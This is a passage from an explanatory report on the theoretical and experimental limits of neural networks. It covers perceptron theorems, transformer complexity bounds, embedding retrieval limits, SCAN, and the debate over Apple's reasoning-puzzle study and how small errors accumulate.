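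Suppose the machine correctly rejects the figure with both strokes up. Moving only the left stroke down must raise the total above θ, and so must moving only the right one. No test covers both ends, so moving both strokes down adds the two increases. The total is even higher, and the machine wrongly accepts a figure in two pieces. This is the exclusive-or problem on a larger scale, with the positions of the two strokes as inputs.

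Limiting the number of points each test can examine, instead of the area, does not help much. On a 100-by-100 grid, some tests would have to examine many hundreds of points each. A conventional program, which works through the picture step by step, needs very little memory for the same task.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people can't see parity or connectedness either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but a weaker answer to Minsky and Papert's engineering concern that machines that worked in small demonstrations might not work at a useful size. They also found tasks for which suitable weights exist but the time needed to learn them grows faster than exponentially with the number of points, so a guarantee that learning will eventually succeed can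 be of little practical use.

### The conjecture about several layers

Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about machines with several layers of adjustable weights. In a passage that Olazaran quotes, they give only their "intuitive judgement that the extension [to several layers] is sterile", and say that confirming or rejecting this judgement is an important research problem. They also allow that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for such machines.

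Two research groups had moved away from neural networks before the book appeared in 1969, which fits poorly with the popular account that it ended research on them for more than a decade. In 1961 a researcher called Hawkins wrote that multilayer arrangements could compute any logical function, but that nobody knew a general way to train the intermediate layers. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried repeatedly to train them, failed, and moved to adaptive antennas and filters in the mid-1960s. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had the same difficulty, was also running out of money, and switched to a robot controlled by symbolic programs.

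Minsky could still have influenced them. He had argued against perceptrons for years and had advised the Stanford Research Institute, which hired one of his former students for its new project. Minsky and Papert (1967) had also published some of their work on classifying geometric properties, in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, two years before the book. In a later article, Olazaran gives a sociological explanation of the official verdict that neural networks had to be abandoned, attributing it to the rise of symbolic artificial intelligence as an established field with its own system for allocating resources. Papert wrote in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert site, that the standard history gave him a role in a romantic story.

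The book's theorems are true of the machines they describe, so Olazaran goes too far in claiming that nothing in its case against the perceptron was intrinsically compelling. His claim is easier to defend when applied to the book's extension of that case from one trainable layer to several, because the book supported the extension only with an intuition.

The proof also gave no help with training. Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the correct output, but the training examples contain no correct output for a hidden unit. Trying small changes to the hidden unit's weights doesn't help either, because a threshold unit's output usually stays exactly the same. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that every small change has some effect. Calculus then shows how the loss L depends on a weight w leading into a hidden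 unit:

∂L/∂w = δ × v × s′ × x.

Here x is the input arriving through w, s′ is the slope of the hidden unit's curve, v is the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit, and δ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output unit's sum. The algorithm computes δ at the output and passes it backwards to calculate how each hidden weight affects the loss.

Nothing in the four inequalities suggests this procedure. The procedure also lacks the kind of guarantee Minsky and Papert were looking for, since it can settle on poor weights even when good ones exist. In an epilogue added in 1988, they predicted that networks trained this way would fail to scale up. Today's language models, which developers train by backpropagation, are strong evidence against that prediction, though they do not contradict the theorems.

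### A single pass through a transformer

Researchers have since proved limits for transformers by comparing them with circuits. A threshold circuit is a network of gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A constant-depth family has one circuit for each input length n. The number of gates may grow as a polynomial in n, such as n³, but the depth stays fixed. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such families can solve.

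Parity belongs to TC⁰ because two layers of threshold gates can compute it. For n inputs, the first layer has n gates, and gate j switches on if at least j inputs are on. If m inputs are on, then gates 1 to m are on. The second layer is a single output gate that adds the odd-numbered gates, subtracts the even-numbered ones and fires if the result exceeds 0.5. The result is 1 − 1 + 1 and so on for m terms, which is 1 when m is odd and 0 when it is even. Every gate in the first layer receives every input, as expected from Minsky and Papert's theorem.

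In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that one forward pass of a transformer, the computation that produces one token, also falls within TC⁰. They assume that the number of bits used to store each number grows only as the logarithm of n. Roughly, they argue that attention multiplies, divides and adds such numbers, and that constant-depth threshold circuits can do all of this, even when adding n numbers. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and the network has a fixed number of layers, so a longer input makes the whole circuit wider but no deeper. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher numerical precision than anyone could use in practice, so more precise arithmetic would not remove the limit.

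Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism, which is also the design's main advantage. Problems in TC⁰ are those that enough processors working in parallel can solve in constant time. Transformers train efficiently on huge amounts of text because they do so much of their work in parallel, and any other architecture that scales equally well will probably face a similar restriction.

An upper bound on what a method can compute rules out a task only if the task lies outside that bound. Suppose someone has five cups in a row and makes n swaps, and a model must say where each cup ends up. No known constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size can do this for every n, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it. The failure of one-pass transformers on long sequences of swaps is therefore an established limit, in this report's terms, only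 if that belief is correct. The theorem also doesn't give the number of swaps at which a particular model fails. For any fixed number, some large enough transformer would succeed.

### What writing intermediate steps adds

A model that writes a chain of thought performs a new forward pass for every token, and each pass can read everything written so far. In the cups problem, the model can write down the arrangement after each swap. Each update is easy, and the number of updates can grow with the problem, so the model can use many passes to do a serial computation that is too long for one.

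According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) showed that transformers that write out a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P, the class an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues showed separately that written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

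In the proofs, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a long tape of symbols and a head that reads, writes and moves one cell at a time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) outlines the construction. At each step, the transformer writes tokens that record the machine's state and what the machine did to the tape. To take the next step, it finds the head's position by adding up all the earlier movements, then looks up what the machine last wrote there.

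| Written steps | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to the input length | At least every function computable in linear time |
| Polynomial in the input length | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Whatever a Turing machine can compute |

The rows use slightly different idealised transformers. All the positive results show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them or that a real model can write thousands of steps without a mistake.

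The theory mostly explained a remedy that people already had. Experiments had shown by January 2022, some months before *The Parallelism Tradeoff* appeared, that prompting a model for intermediate steps can help. The proofs showed that a single pass lacks serial computation, which those experiments could not establish. They also leave other remedies open, since a network can gain depth by repeating an internal computation, as Geiping and colleagues' network does.

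### How many sets of documents a vector can single out

Many search systems use an embedding model, a neural network that turns each document and each query into a list of d numbers, called a vector. The system computes the document vectors in advance. When a query arrives, the system returns the k documents whose vectors have the highest inner product with the query's vector. The inner product is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding numbers.

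In two dimensions, some results are impossible. If all vectors have length 1, they lie on a circle, and the system returns the documents nearest to the query. When documents A, B, C and D lie around the circle in that order, the two nearest to any query are always neighbours, so no query can return A and C without B or D. In three dimensions, the four documents can lie at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a query can then return any of the six pairs.

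Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general version. They require every relevant document to score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one, so that small errors don't change the result. If there are n documents and every set of k of them is the answer to some query, then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, or d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

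The proof bounds how many queries can fit into the space. If S and T are two different sets, with document i only in S and document j only in T, then the query for S must score i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T must score j at least 2γ above i. Since document vectors have length 1, the two queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions is proportional to the radius to the power d, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d queries fit.

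Weller and colleagues use γ = 0.1, a score gap of 0.2, which they consider roughly standard for current models. Each extra dimension then multiplies the number of possible sets by at most 11. With a million documents, the minimum dimension is 12 for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Most web search embeddings have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

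The strength of this bound comes almost entirely from the margin. Without a margin, four dimensions are enough to return every pair from any number of documents. One arrangement that achieves this puts the documents at different values of t on the curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t)/√2. For documents at a and b, the product (1 − cos(t − a))(1 − cos(t − b)) is zero at those two points and positive everywhere else. It also equals a constant minus a weighted sum of the four coordinates, so a query made of those weights gives the two documents the highest scores. But the gaps between scores shrink so quickly as documents are added that, with a million evenly spaced documents, some would be smaller than the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic.

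Weller and colleagues looked for the limit in practice by adjusting the vectors directly to fit the test answers, without a language model. They kept adding documents until the optimiser could no longer get every pair right. Getting every pair right for 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, while the theorem requires only 4. Extrapolating their fitted curve to much larger vectors puts the limit at about 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

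They treat this as the best case for any embedding model. That is reasonable as a practical forecast, but the result depends on what the optimiser can find as well as on what vectors can represent. For four dimensions, the fitted formula gives a breaking point of about seven documents, whereas the curve above can accommodate any number.

### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. Its documents are short descriptions of what 50,000 invented people like, and its 1,000 queries have the form "who likes X?" Each query has two correct answers, both from the same group of 46 people. That group has 1,035 possible pairs, so the 1,000 queries cover almost all of them.

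Leading embedding models with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100. In a smaller version of the test with only the 46 people, the best model placed fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. Unfamiliar material doesn't seem to be the reason, because fine-tuning one model on similar examples raised the share of correct documents in its top ten from nearly zero to only 2.8%. The model could learn the task when trained on the test itself.

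The theorem does not explain these failures. For pairs among 46 documents and γ = 0.1, it requires three dimensions, and Weller and colleagues' optimiser found a solution with 12. Models with hundreds of times more dimensions than the theorem requires must be failing for some other reason. Scores did improve with more dimensions, but Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the results on the small version suggest other weaknesses in the architecture. Nobody has yet traced the failures to their cause.

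The bound relies on giving each document a single vector of modest size. Other retrieval designs drop that assumption in different ways:

| Design | What changes | Result on LIMIT | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse (BM25) | One dimension for each word, so thousands of dimensions | Nearly perfect on the full version | Matches words, not meanings |
| Multi-vector (GTE-ModernColBERT) | Several vectors for each document | Much better than single vectors, but far from solved | Few versions exist for complex instructions |
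| Reranker (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | The model reads the query and documents together | 100% on the small version | Too costly to run on every document in a large collection |

BM25 lost its advantage when Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the documents with synonyms. Its score on the small version fell by more than 89%, and it did worse than most of the embedding models. A common compromise is to use a method that needs little compute to pick out candidates and a reranker to sort them. This works only if the candidates include the right documents.

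### Do language models fail above a given complexity?

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) presents a much broader theorem, that a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate" if a prompt of length N contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, with n smaller than N. A transformer processing N tokens, each represented by d numbers, performs roughly N² × d operations, however hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka measured a small Llama model on prompts of 17 tokens, and it always used the same 109 billion or so operations. The proof cites the time-hierarchy theorem, by which computers with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems.

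The cited theorem proves that some problems need more than a given amount of time, but not that any particular task is one of them, and Sikka and Sikka's own examples are doubtful. Multiplying two n × n matrices, for example, takes about n³ operations by the usual method. But the prompt must contain both matrices, which hold 2n² numbers, so it has at least 2n² tokens. By Sikka and Sikka's formula, the model then performs at least 4n⁴ × d operations, far more than n³.

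In another example, Sikka and Sikka confuse a question with one slow way of answering it. Listing every string of k tokens from a set of n takes about n^k steps. They say that finding how many strings there are also takes about n^k steps, but a model can find the number by computing n^k, without listing the strings.

Long outputs are a more serious problem for the theorem, because N² × d is roughly the number of operations needed to produce one token. A model that writes T tokens performs T passes, and T can grow with the task. Listing strings requires an enormous output, but a simple rule, like counting, produces each string from the previous one. Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that for any polynomial-time task, including those that need n³ operations or more, some transformer can do it if allowed to write enough steps. The claim that language models as such cannot do these tasks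 is therefore false, at least for the idealised transformers in that result.

Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models only briefly. They don't believe the extra tokens help, because each pass still has limited complexity and the token budget is too small for many tasks. A Turing machine also does very little at each step, so the limit on each pass is no obstacle by itself. They are right about the budget, since listing all strings of 40 tokens from a set of two would mean writing over a trillion strings. But conventional programs also have limits on how long they can run.

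The proof also doesn't cover external tools. An agent can write a short program and have a computer run it, but the theorem counts only the operations inside the language model. Sikka and Sikka mention composite systems as one way to reduce the problem and accept that several models together can do more than one. This is hard to reconcile with a theorem that explicitly includes agents.

They also argue that agents can't check each other's work, because checking is often at least as hard as solving. But checking is easier than solving for matrix multiplication. We can check whether AB = C for n × n matrices by choosing a random list r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr, which takes about n² operations instead of n³. A wrong C passes with probability at most one half, so it passes 20 independent checks less than once in a million times. Their main example of hard checking is whether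 a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing it with every alternative would mean examining about 10¹⁷ routes, but dynamic programming, a standard exact method, needs only about 400 million basic steps.

Despite these objections, a narrower claim holds: a model that must answer in a fixed number of tokens, without tools, will fail at sufficiently demanding computations. But it doesn't have to hallucinate, because it could answer that the task is too large. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) also offers an impossibility proof, but notes that the proof doesn't explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities. Neither proof explains why a model invents the date of a minor battle, since looking up a date takes hardly any computation.

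### Choosing which assumption to drop

A proof that a method cannot do something rules out more data, better prompts and longer training as remedies. It also lists assumptions, and dropping any one that the proof needs might remove the limit. In practice, people have tended to drop whichever assumption was easiest to drop.

A perceptron's tests could each have examined the whole image, but the number of possible tests would have become unmanageable. Adding a trainable hidden layer required far fewer units. Researchers knew about this option before Minsky and Papert published their book, but it did not become practical on a wide scale until the 1980s because it needed a new learning procedure. Letting transformers take more than one pass to answer required only extra tokens at first, and existing models could already do it. Making the network deeper for longer inputs, or having it process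 text strictly in order, would have meant changing the architecture and perhaps losing some of the parallelism that makes training affordable. Search engines, too, could add a reranker without replacing their embedding models.

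## Controlled tasks that are made harder step by step

A proof can cover problems of every size, but it rarely gives the size at which a particular model starts to fail. To find that size, researchers write a program that generates one kind of problem with a single difficulty setting, such as the number of digits in a multiplication. They raise the setting until the model's accuracy falls to about zero.

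This design makes several mundane explanations of a failure less likely. A program can usually check the answers exactly, without a hand-made answer key. The model is unlikely to have seen the same problems in training. Because the rules stay the same as the problems grow, a model that solves the small ones has presumably understood the instructions.

The main weakness of these tasks is that changing one setting usually changes several things at once. A bigger puzzle takes more steps, but it also has a longer answer, and the training data probably contains fewer examples like it. Researchers can therefore agree on where a model's accuracy collapsed but disagree about why. Small samples also make the point of collapse uncertain, since a model that solves 11% of the puzzles of a given size will fail 25 attempts in a row about 5% of the time.

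### SCAN and the length split

Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether neural networks can combine words in this way. In their test, SCAN, a network has to translate commands in a tiny fragment of English into sequences of actions.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
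| jump left | turn left, jump |
| jump opposite left | turn left, turn left, jump |
| jump around right | turn right and jump, four times |
| look thrice after jump | jump, look, look, look |

The language has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 commands. No command is longer than 9 words, but some require 48 actions. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then output the actions one by one. They tried 180 configurations and trained each five times. When they chose the test commands at random, the best configuration got 99.8% right. A network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% right.

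The length split was much harder. The networks trained on all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions and were tested on the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. Every word and construction in the test had appeared in training, but the best configuration got only 20.8% right.

Lake and Baroni tested two narrower explanations. The first was that the networks gave the right answer a higher probability than the one they produced, but the procedure for choosing their output missed it. This almost never happened. The second was that the networks ended their output too early. When the researchers forced them to produce the correct number of actions, the best configuration's accuracy rose to 60.2%, which closed about half of the gap to a perfect score. Accuracy still fell from 96% on commands needing 24 actions to 23% on those needing 48, so stopping too early was a large part of the problem but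 not all of it.

Another experiment tested whether the networks could use a new verb in longer commands, as a person could with "dax". During training, they saw "jump" only on its own, but saw other verbs in every combination. They then got at most 1.2% of the longer commands with "jump" right. When "turn left" was the isolated command instead, the best score was 90.3%, probably because turning left is also part of the answer to many other commands. Adding 32 different combinations with "jump" to the training set raised accuracy to 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but they needed many examples of combinations that a person could work out from a rule.

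Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules, such as "translate 'x twice' by writing the translation of x two times". They suggested training networks on many small tasks with similar rules, building in functions for interpreting particular words, or adding a structured memory such as a stack, which returns the most recently stored item first.

### What removed the failure on SCAN

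The more structured designs worked on SCAN's length split. *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (2020) reports 100% in five separate runs for a network that operates a symbolic stack machine. Adding a stack without the symbolic machine did not help. *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020), which took a rule-learning approach, also reports 100%. But success on SCAN did not always carry over to other tasks. According to *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (2022), the stack machine scored about 0% on PCFG, another test of compositional generalisation, while the paper's own system scored 100% on both SCAN and PCFG.

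Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small transformer on many related tasks. It got 0.22% of the commands wrong on the "jump" test, while the same architecture with ordinary training got 99.27% wrong. The failure with new words therefore came from how the network learned, and fixing it did not require a new architecture. The new training still had an error rate of 100% on the length split, so the two failures on SCAN did not come from a single missing ability, as they had seemed to.

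Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) eventually came close to a perfect score on the length split with the prompting method in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They first gave a language model eight examples of how to split a command into parts. For example, "look around right thrice" becomes "look right", "look around right" and "look around right thrice". The model then translated the parts in order, with 14 worked translations and its own earlier answers in the prompt. One GPT-3 model scored 99.7% this way. It scored 16.2% with the same 14 translations and a chain of thought but no splitting, and 16.7% with plain examples.

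So a standard language model could pass the length split without a stack or any further training. But people had done some of the work. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translations to cover the meaning of the entire command language, and *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) points out that eight examples of splitting are enough because SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules. The model also wrote repeated actions in shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script expanded. The shorthand made long answers much shorter, but the chain-of-thought prompt used it too and still failed. The result also depended on the model, since two others in the same family scored 76.0% and 60.7% with the same method.

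The recurrent networks were trained only on SCAN, while GPT-3 had already been trained on a vast amount of text. The prompting result therefore doesn't show that Lake and Baroni misdiagnosed the networks they tested, though it does show that their list of remedies was incomplete. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) disputed the test's central assumption, arguing that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

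### Multiplication and matched fragments

Large language models had a similar problem with arithmetic. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks: multiplying increasingly long numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the highest sum. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. Accuracy on all three tasks fell almost to zero as the problems grew.

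To test whether the models had simply seen too few examples, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training set and failed on larger ones. Training on written-out intermediate steps gave the same pattern. They also kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, in case a general mechanism emerged late, as one had in Nanda and colleagues' experiments with modular addition. These longer runs cost $50,000 without written steps and $40,000 with them, and neither improved accuracy on larger problems.

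They concluded that the models match fragments of a problem to fragments they have seen. Two findings support this. The partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared in the training data much more often than those behind wrong answers. When GPT-3 multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size outside its training set, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps. A model that derived its answers from those steps should rarely reach a correct answer after a mistake.

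Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers might be inherently limited on such tasks and called for fundamental innovations. Their experiments are good evidence that more data of the same kind would not have helped GPT-3 much, but weaker evidence about transformers in general, because the researchers could fine-tune only one model and did not try reinforcement learning. They also note that transformers can in principle express solutions to all three tasks, so this problem is different from the limits on a single pass through the network, and a better training procedure might have been enough to solve it.

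### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models, which do learn by reinforcement learning. They distrusted mathematics benchmarks because models may have seen the problems in training. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better in 2025. They therefore used four puzzles whose size N they could adjust.

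| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river, with no actor near another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Grows roughly in proportion to N |
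| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks from two stacks into one stack in a given order | Grows roughly in proportion to N |

A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal one made the whole solution wrong. Solutions did not have to be the shortest possible. Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with their counterparts without long reasoning. They took 25 samples for each puzzle and size, and allowed these models up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

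On small puzzles, the standard models matched or outperformed the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero, however much computation they had. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks.

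As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the point of collapse, the chains unexpectedly became shorter, although most were far below the token limit. This was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and less clear in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far such reasoning can scale.

They also put a solution algorithm in the prompt, but in both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping the collapse came at about the same puzzle size as without it. The Hanoi algorithm determines every move, so the models were failing at something other than finding a plan. However, it is written recursively (to move eight disks, first move seven), so following it means keeping track of many nested instructions. The Checker Jumping algorithm is much less helpful. It only tells the model to try possible moves and back up from dead ends,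 so the model still has to search.

The number of moves a puzzle needs doesn't fully explain where the models failed. They solved more than half of some Hanoi puzzles that need about 100 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which needs 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing may be rarer on the web, so the models may have seen fewer examples of it in training. If so, the point of collapse depends partly on the training data, and a collapse on one puzzle is poor evidence of a general limit on reasoning.

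### Unsolvable puzzles and shortened answers

The first widely discussed objections came within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen, who credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Apple had tested such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures. Large benchmarks also contain faulty items, but here a generator produced an unsolvable puzzle at every size above five pairs.

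Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. When someone else tried to repeat the Hanoi experiment, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long" and that the pattern continued. To show that the models understood the puzzle, Lawsen asked several of them for a short program that solves it with 15 disks, and they did this with very high accuracy. He calls the test preliminary because he could not afford many trials. Programs for Tower of Hanoi are also common in textbooks, so a model could write one from memory without being able to follow its steps.

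Lawsen first estimated when the models would run out of tokens by assuming that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step of its reasoning. The number of tokens then grows with the square of the number of moves, so the budget of 64,000 tokens runs out at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Commenters replied that the models go straight to the final list. At ten tokens per move, that list fits until there are 12 or 13 disks. With eight disks it takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the budget. Lawsen accepted the correction and now argues that the models stop because they misjudge how many tokens they have.

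Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that dropped River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. In River Crossing, most of their models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable. In Hanoi, the first wrong move came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and usually within the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. These early errors are a strong reply to the claim that models shorten their answers, because a list that merely stops early contains no wrong moves. Shortening may still matter for the largest puzzles, but it can't be the main reason for failure at eight disks.

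Shojaee and colleagues' reply about random sampling is less convincing. A language model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. They reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token, and it failed at eight disks instead of nine. This shows that randomness was not the cause, but a model whose most probable token is occasionally wrong will still make more mistakes in longer answers.

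### The Spanish replication

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council repeated two of the puzzles with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran ten trials per setting and included only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. The puzzle can be solved for any number of pairs with a boat that holds four people, for up to five pairs with a boat for three, and for up to three pairs with a boat for two.

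Gemini reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple used for its three-pair puzzles. The hardest puzzles had a boat for three and four or five pairs, and five pairs were harder than four.

The success with 100 pairs is not very impressive, because a boat with four places makes the puzzle easy. Two pairs can cross together, and one of them can bring the boat back. No actor is ever separated from his agent, so the rule about rivals is never broken. Repeating this takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs and requires no search. With three places, some pairs have to split up, and the order of crossings matters. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest instead that solutions become more plentiful again beyond five pairs with a boat for three, but by their own criterion those puzzles have no solutions.

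Even so, writing 197 correct crossings is a long task, not much shorter than the 255 moves of Hanoi with eight disks. Gemini still failed at Hanoi around that size, even though Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had split the puzzle into requests for a few moves at a time, each starting from the current position, so no single answer was long. The model also used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle became too hard, which a shortage of space can't explain. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

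Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that output limits were only part of the problem and that the models have real weaknesses in reasoning. Their experiment is evidence against output limits as the full explanation. But splitting the puzzle across several requests doesn't reduce the total number of moves the model has to get right, so a small chance of error at each move could still cause the failure.

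### How small errors add up

Suppose a model writes each token correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. The probability that an answer of T tokens contains no errors is then p^T. For Lawsen's example of 10,000 tokens, this is about 37% when p = 0.9999 and less than 0.005% when p = 0.999. At ten tokens per move, the same formula gives the following results for Tower of Hanoi.

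| Disks | Moves | Success if p = 0.9999 | Success if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.004% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically 0 |

In the last column, accuracy collapses at around eight disks even though the model is as good at each move as before. The drop is sudden because each extra disk doubles the number of moves the model must get right. A collapse in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model's reasoning has broken down.

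Dziri and colleagues had used a more general version of this argument to explain why transformers fail on long calculations. Let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step, and c the probability that a step turns a wrong intermediate result back into a right one. If both stay constant, the probability s of having the right result after n steps is

s_n = (1 − ε) s_{n−1} + c (1 − s_{n−1}).

After many steps, s settles at c / (c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a calculation that continues from a wrong number will reach the right one only by luck. Under this assumption, a calculation with many steps is very unlikely to succeed.

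That assumption is reasonable for a model that writes a calculation straight through, but much less reasonable for one that checks its work. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the long-run probability of success is about 1%. If checking raises c to 0.09, the probability rises to 90%. The theorem is correct, but whether it describes a given model depends on how often that model corrects its mistakes, which has to be measured experimentally. In Apple's puzzles, one wrong move in the final list makes the answer wrong, but a model can still test its moves in the chain of thought before it writes the list.

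The assumption of a constant error rate also fits badly, because models made more mistakes per step on longer problems. At a constant rate, the first mistake would tend to come at about the same move in every large puzzle, but Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. Zhou and colleagues asked a GPT-3 model to join the last letters of a list of words. With a chain of thought, it was right 84.2% of the time for four words. At a constant error rate per word, accuracy for twelve words should be 0.842³, or about 60%, but it was 31.8%. Splitting the task into parts helped, but accuracy still fell from 94.0% for four words to 74.0% for twelve, below the predicted 83%.

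### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for the source of these extra mistakes with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chances would not have fallen that low until turn 69.

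Accuracy may have fallen over many turns because models handle long texts less well, or because a model that has made mistakes goes on making them, since its training taught it to predict text that fits what came before. Sinha and colleagues separated the two explanations by rewriting the record of the model's earlier answers. When the record was entirely correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length mattered. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further, and inserting more of them lowered it more, so errors were not independent.

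Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even where smaller ones were already nearly perfect at a single step. But larger models still tended to make more mistakes when their earlier answers contained errors. Reasoning models did not, so a change in training had removed a failure that extra parameters had not, although developers did not introduce reasoning models for this purpose. Reasoning models also completed more steps when asked to process many words in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer immediately, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

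Sinha and colleagues think the models Apple tested failed in the same way. In their view, the models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, and then made a mistake in carrying it out. This fits well with the models' failure at Hanoi even when they were given the algorithm. It also fits DeepSeek-R1's limits on the two tasks, which are roughly similar. The model managed about 100 steps here and collapsed at Hanoi between 127 and 511 moves, though a step of addition is not the same as moving a disk. The explanation is weaker for River Crossing, where a model that goes wrong at move 4 of 11 has made too few moves to accumulate many errors.

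Their work also changes what a small gain in accuracy is worth. With a constant accuracy p per step, the number of steps H that a model completes with a probability of 50% is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

This gives 69 steps for p = 0.99, 693 for 0.999 and about 6,930 for 0.9999. The improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. A researcher who looked only at single steps might conclude that the method had stopped improving.

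### Checking each move by vote

If small errors cause the collapse, correcting them at every step should prevent it. In November 2025, a team at the company Cognizant reported solving Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They broke the puzzle into individual moves, asked a language model for each move several times, and chose among its answers by vote.

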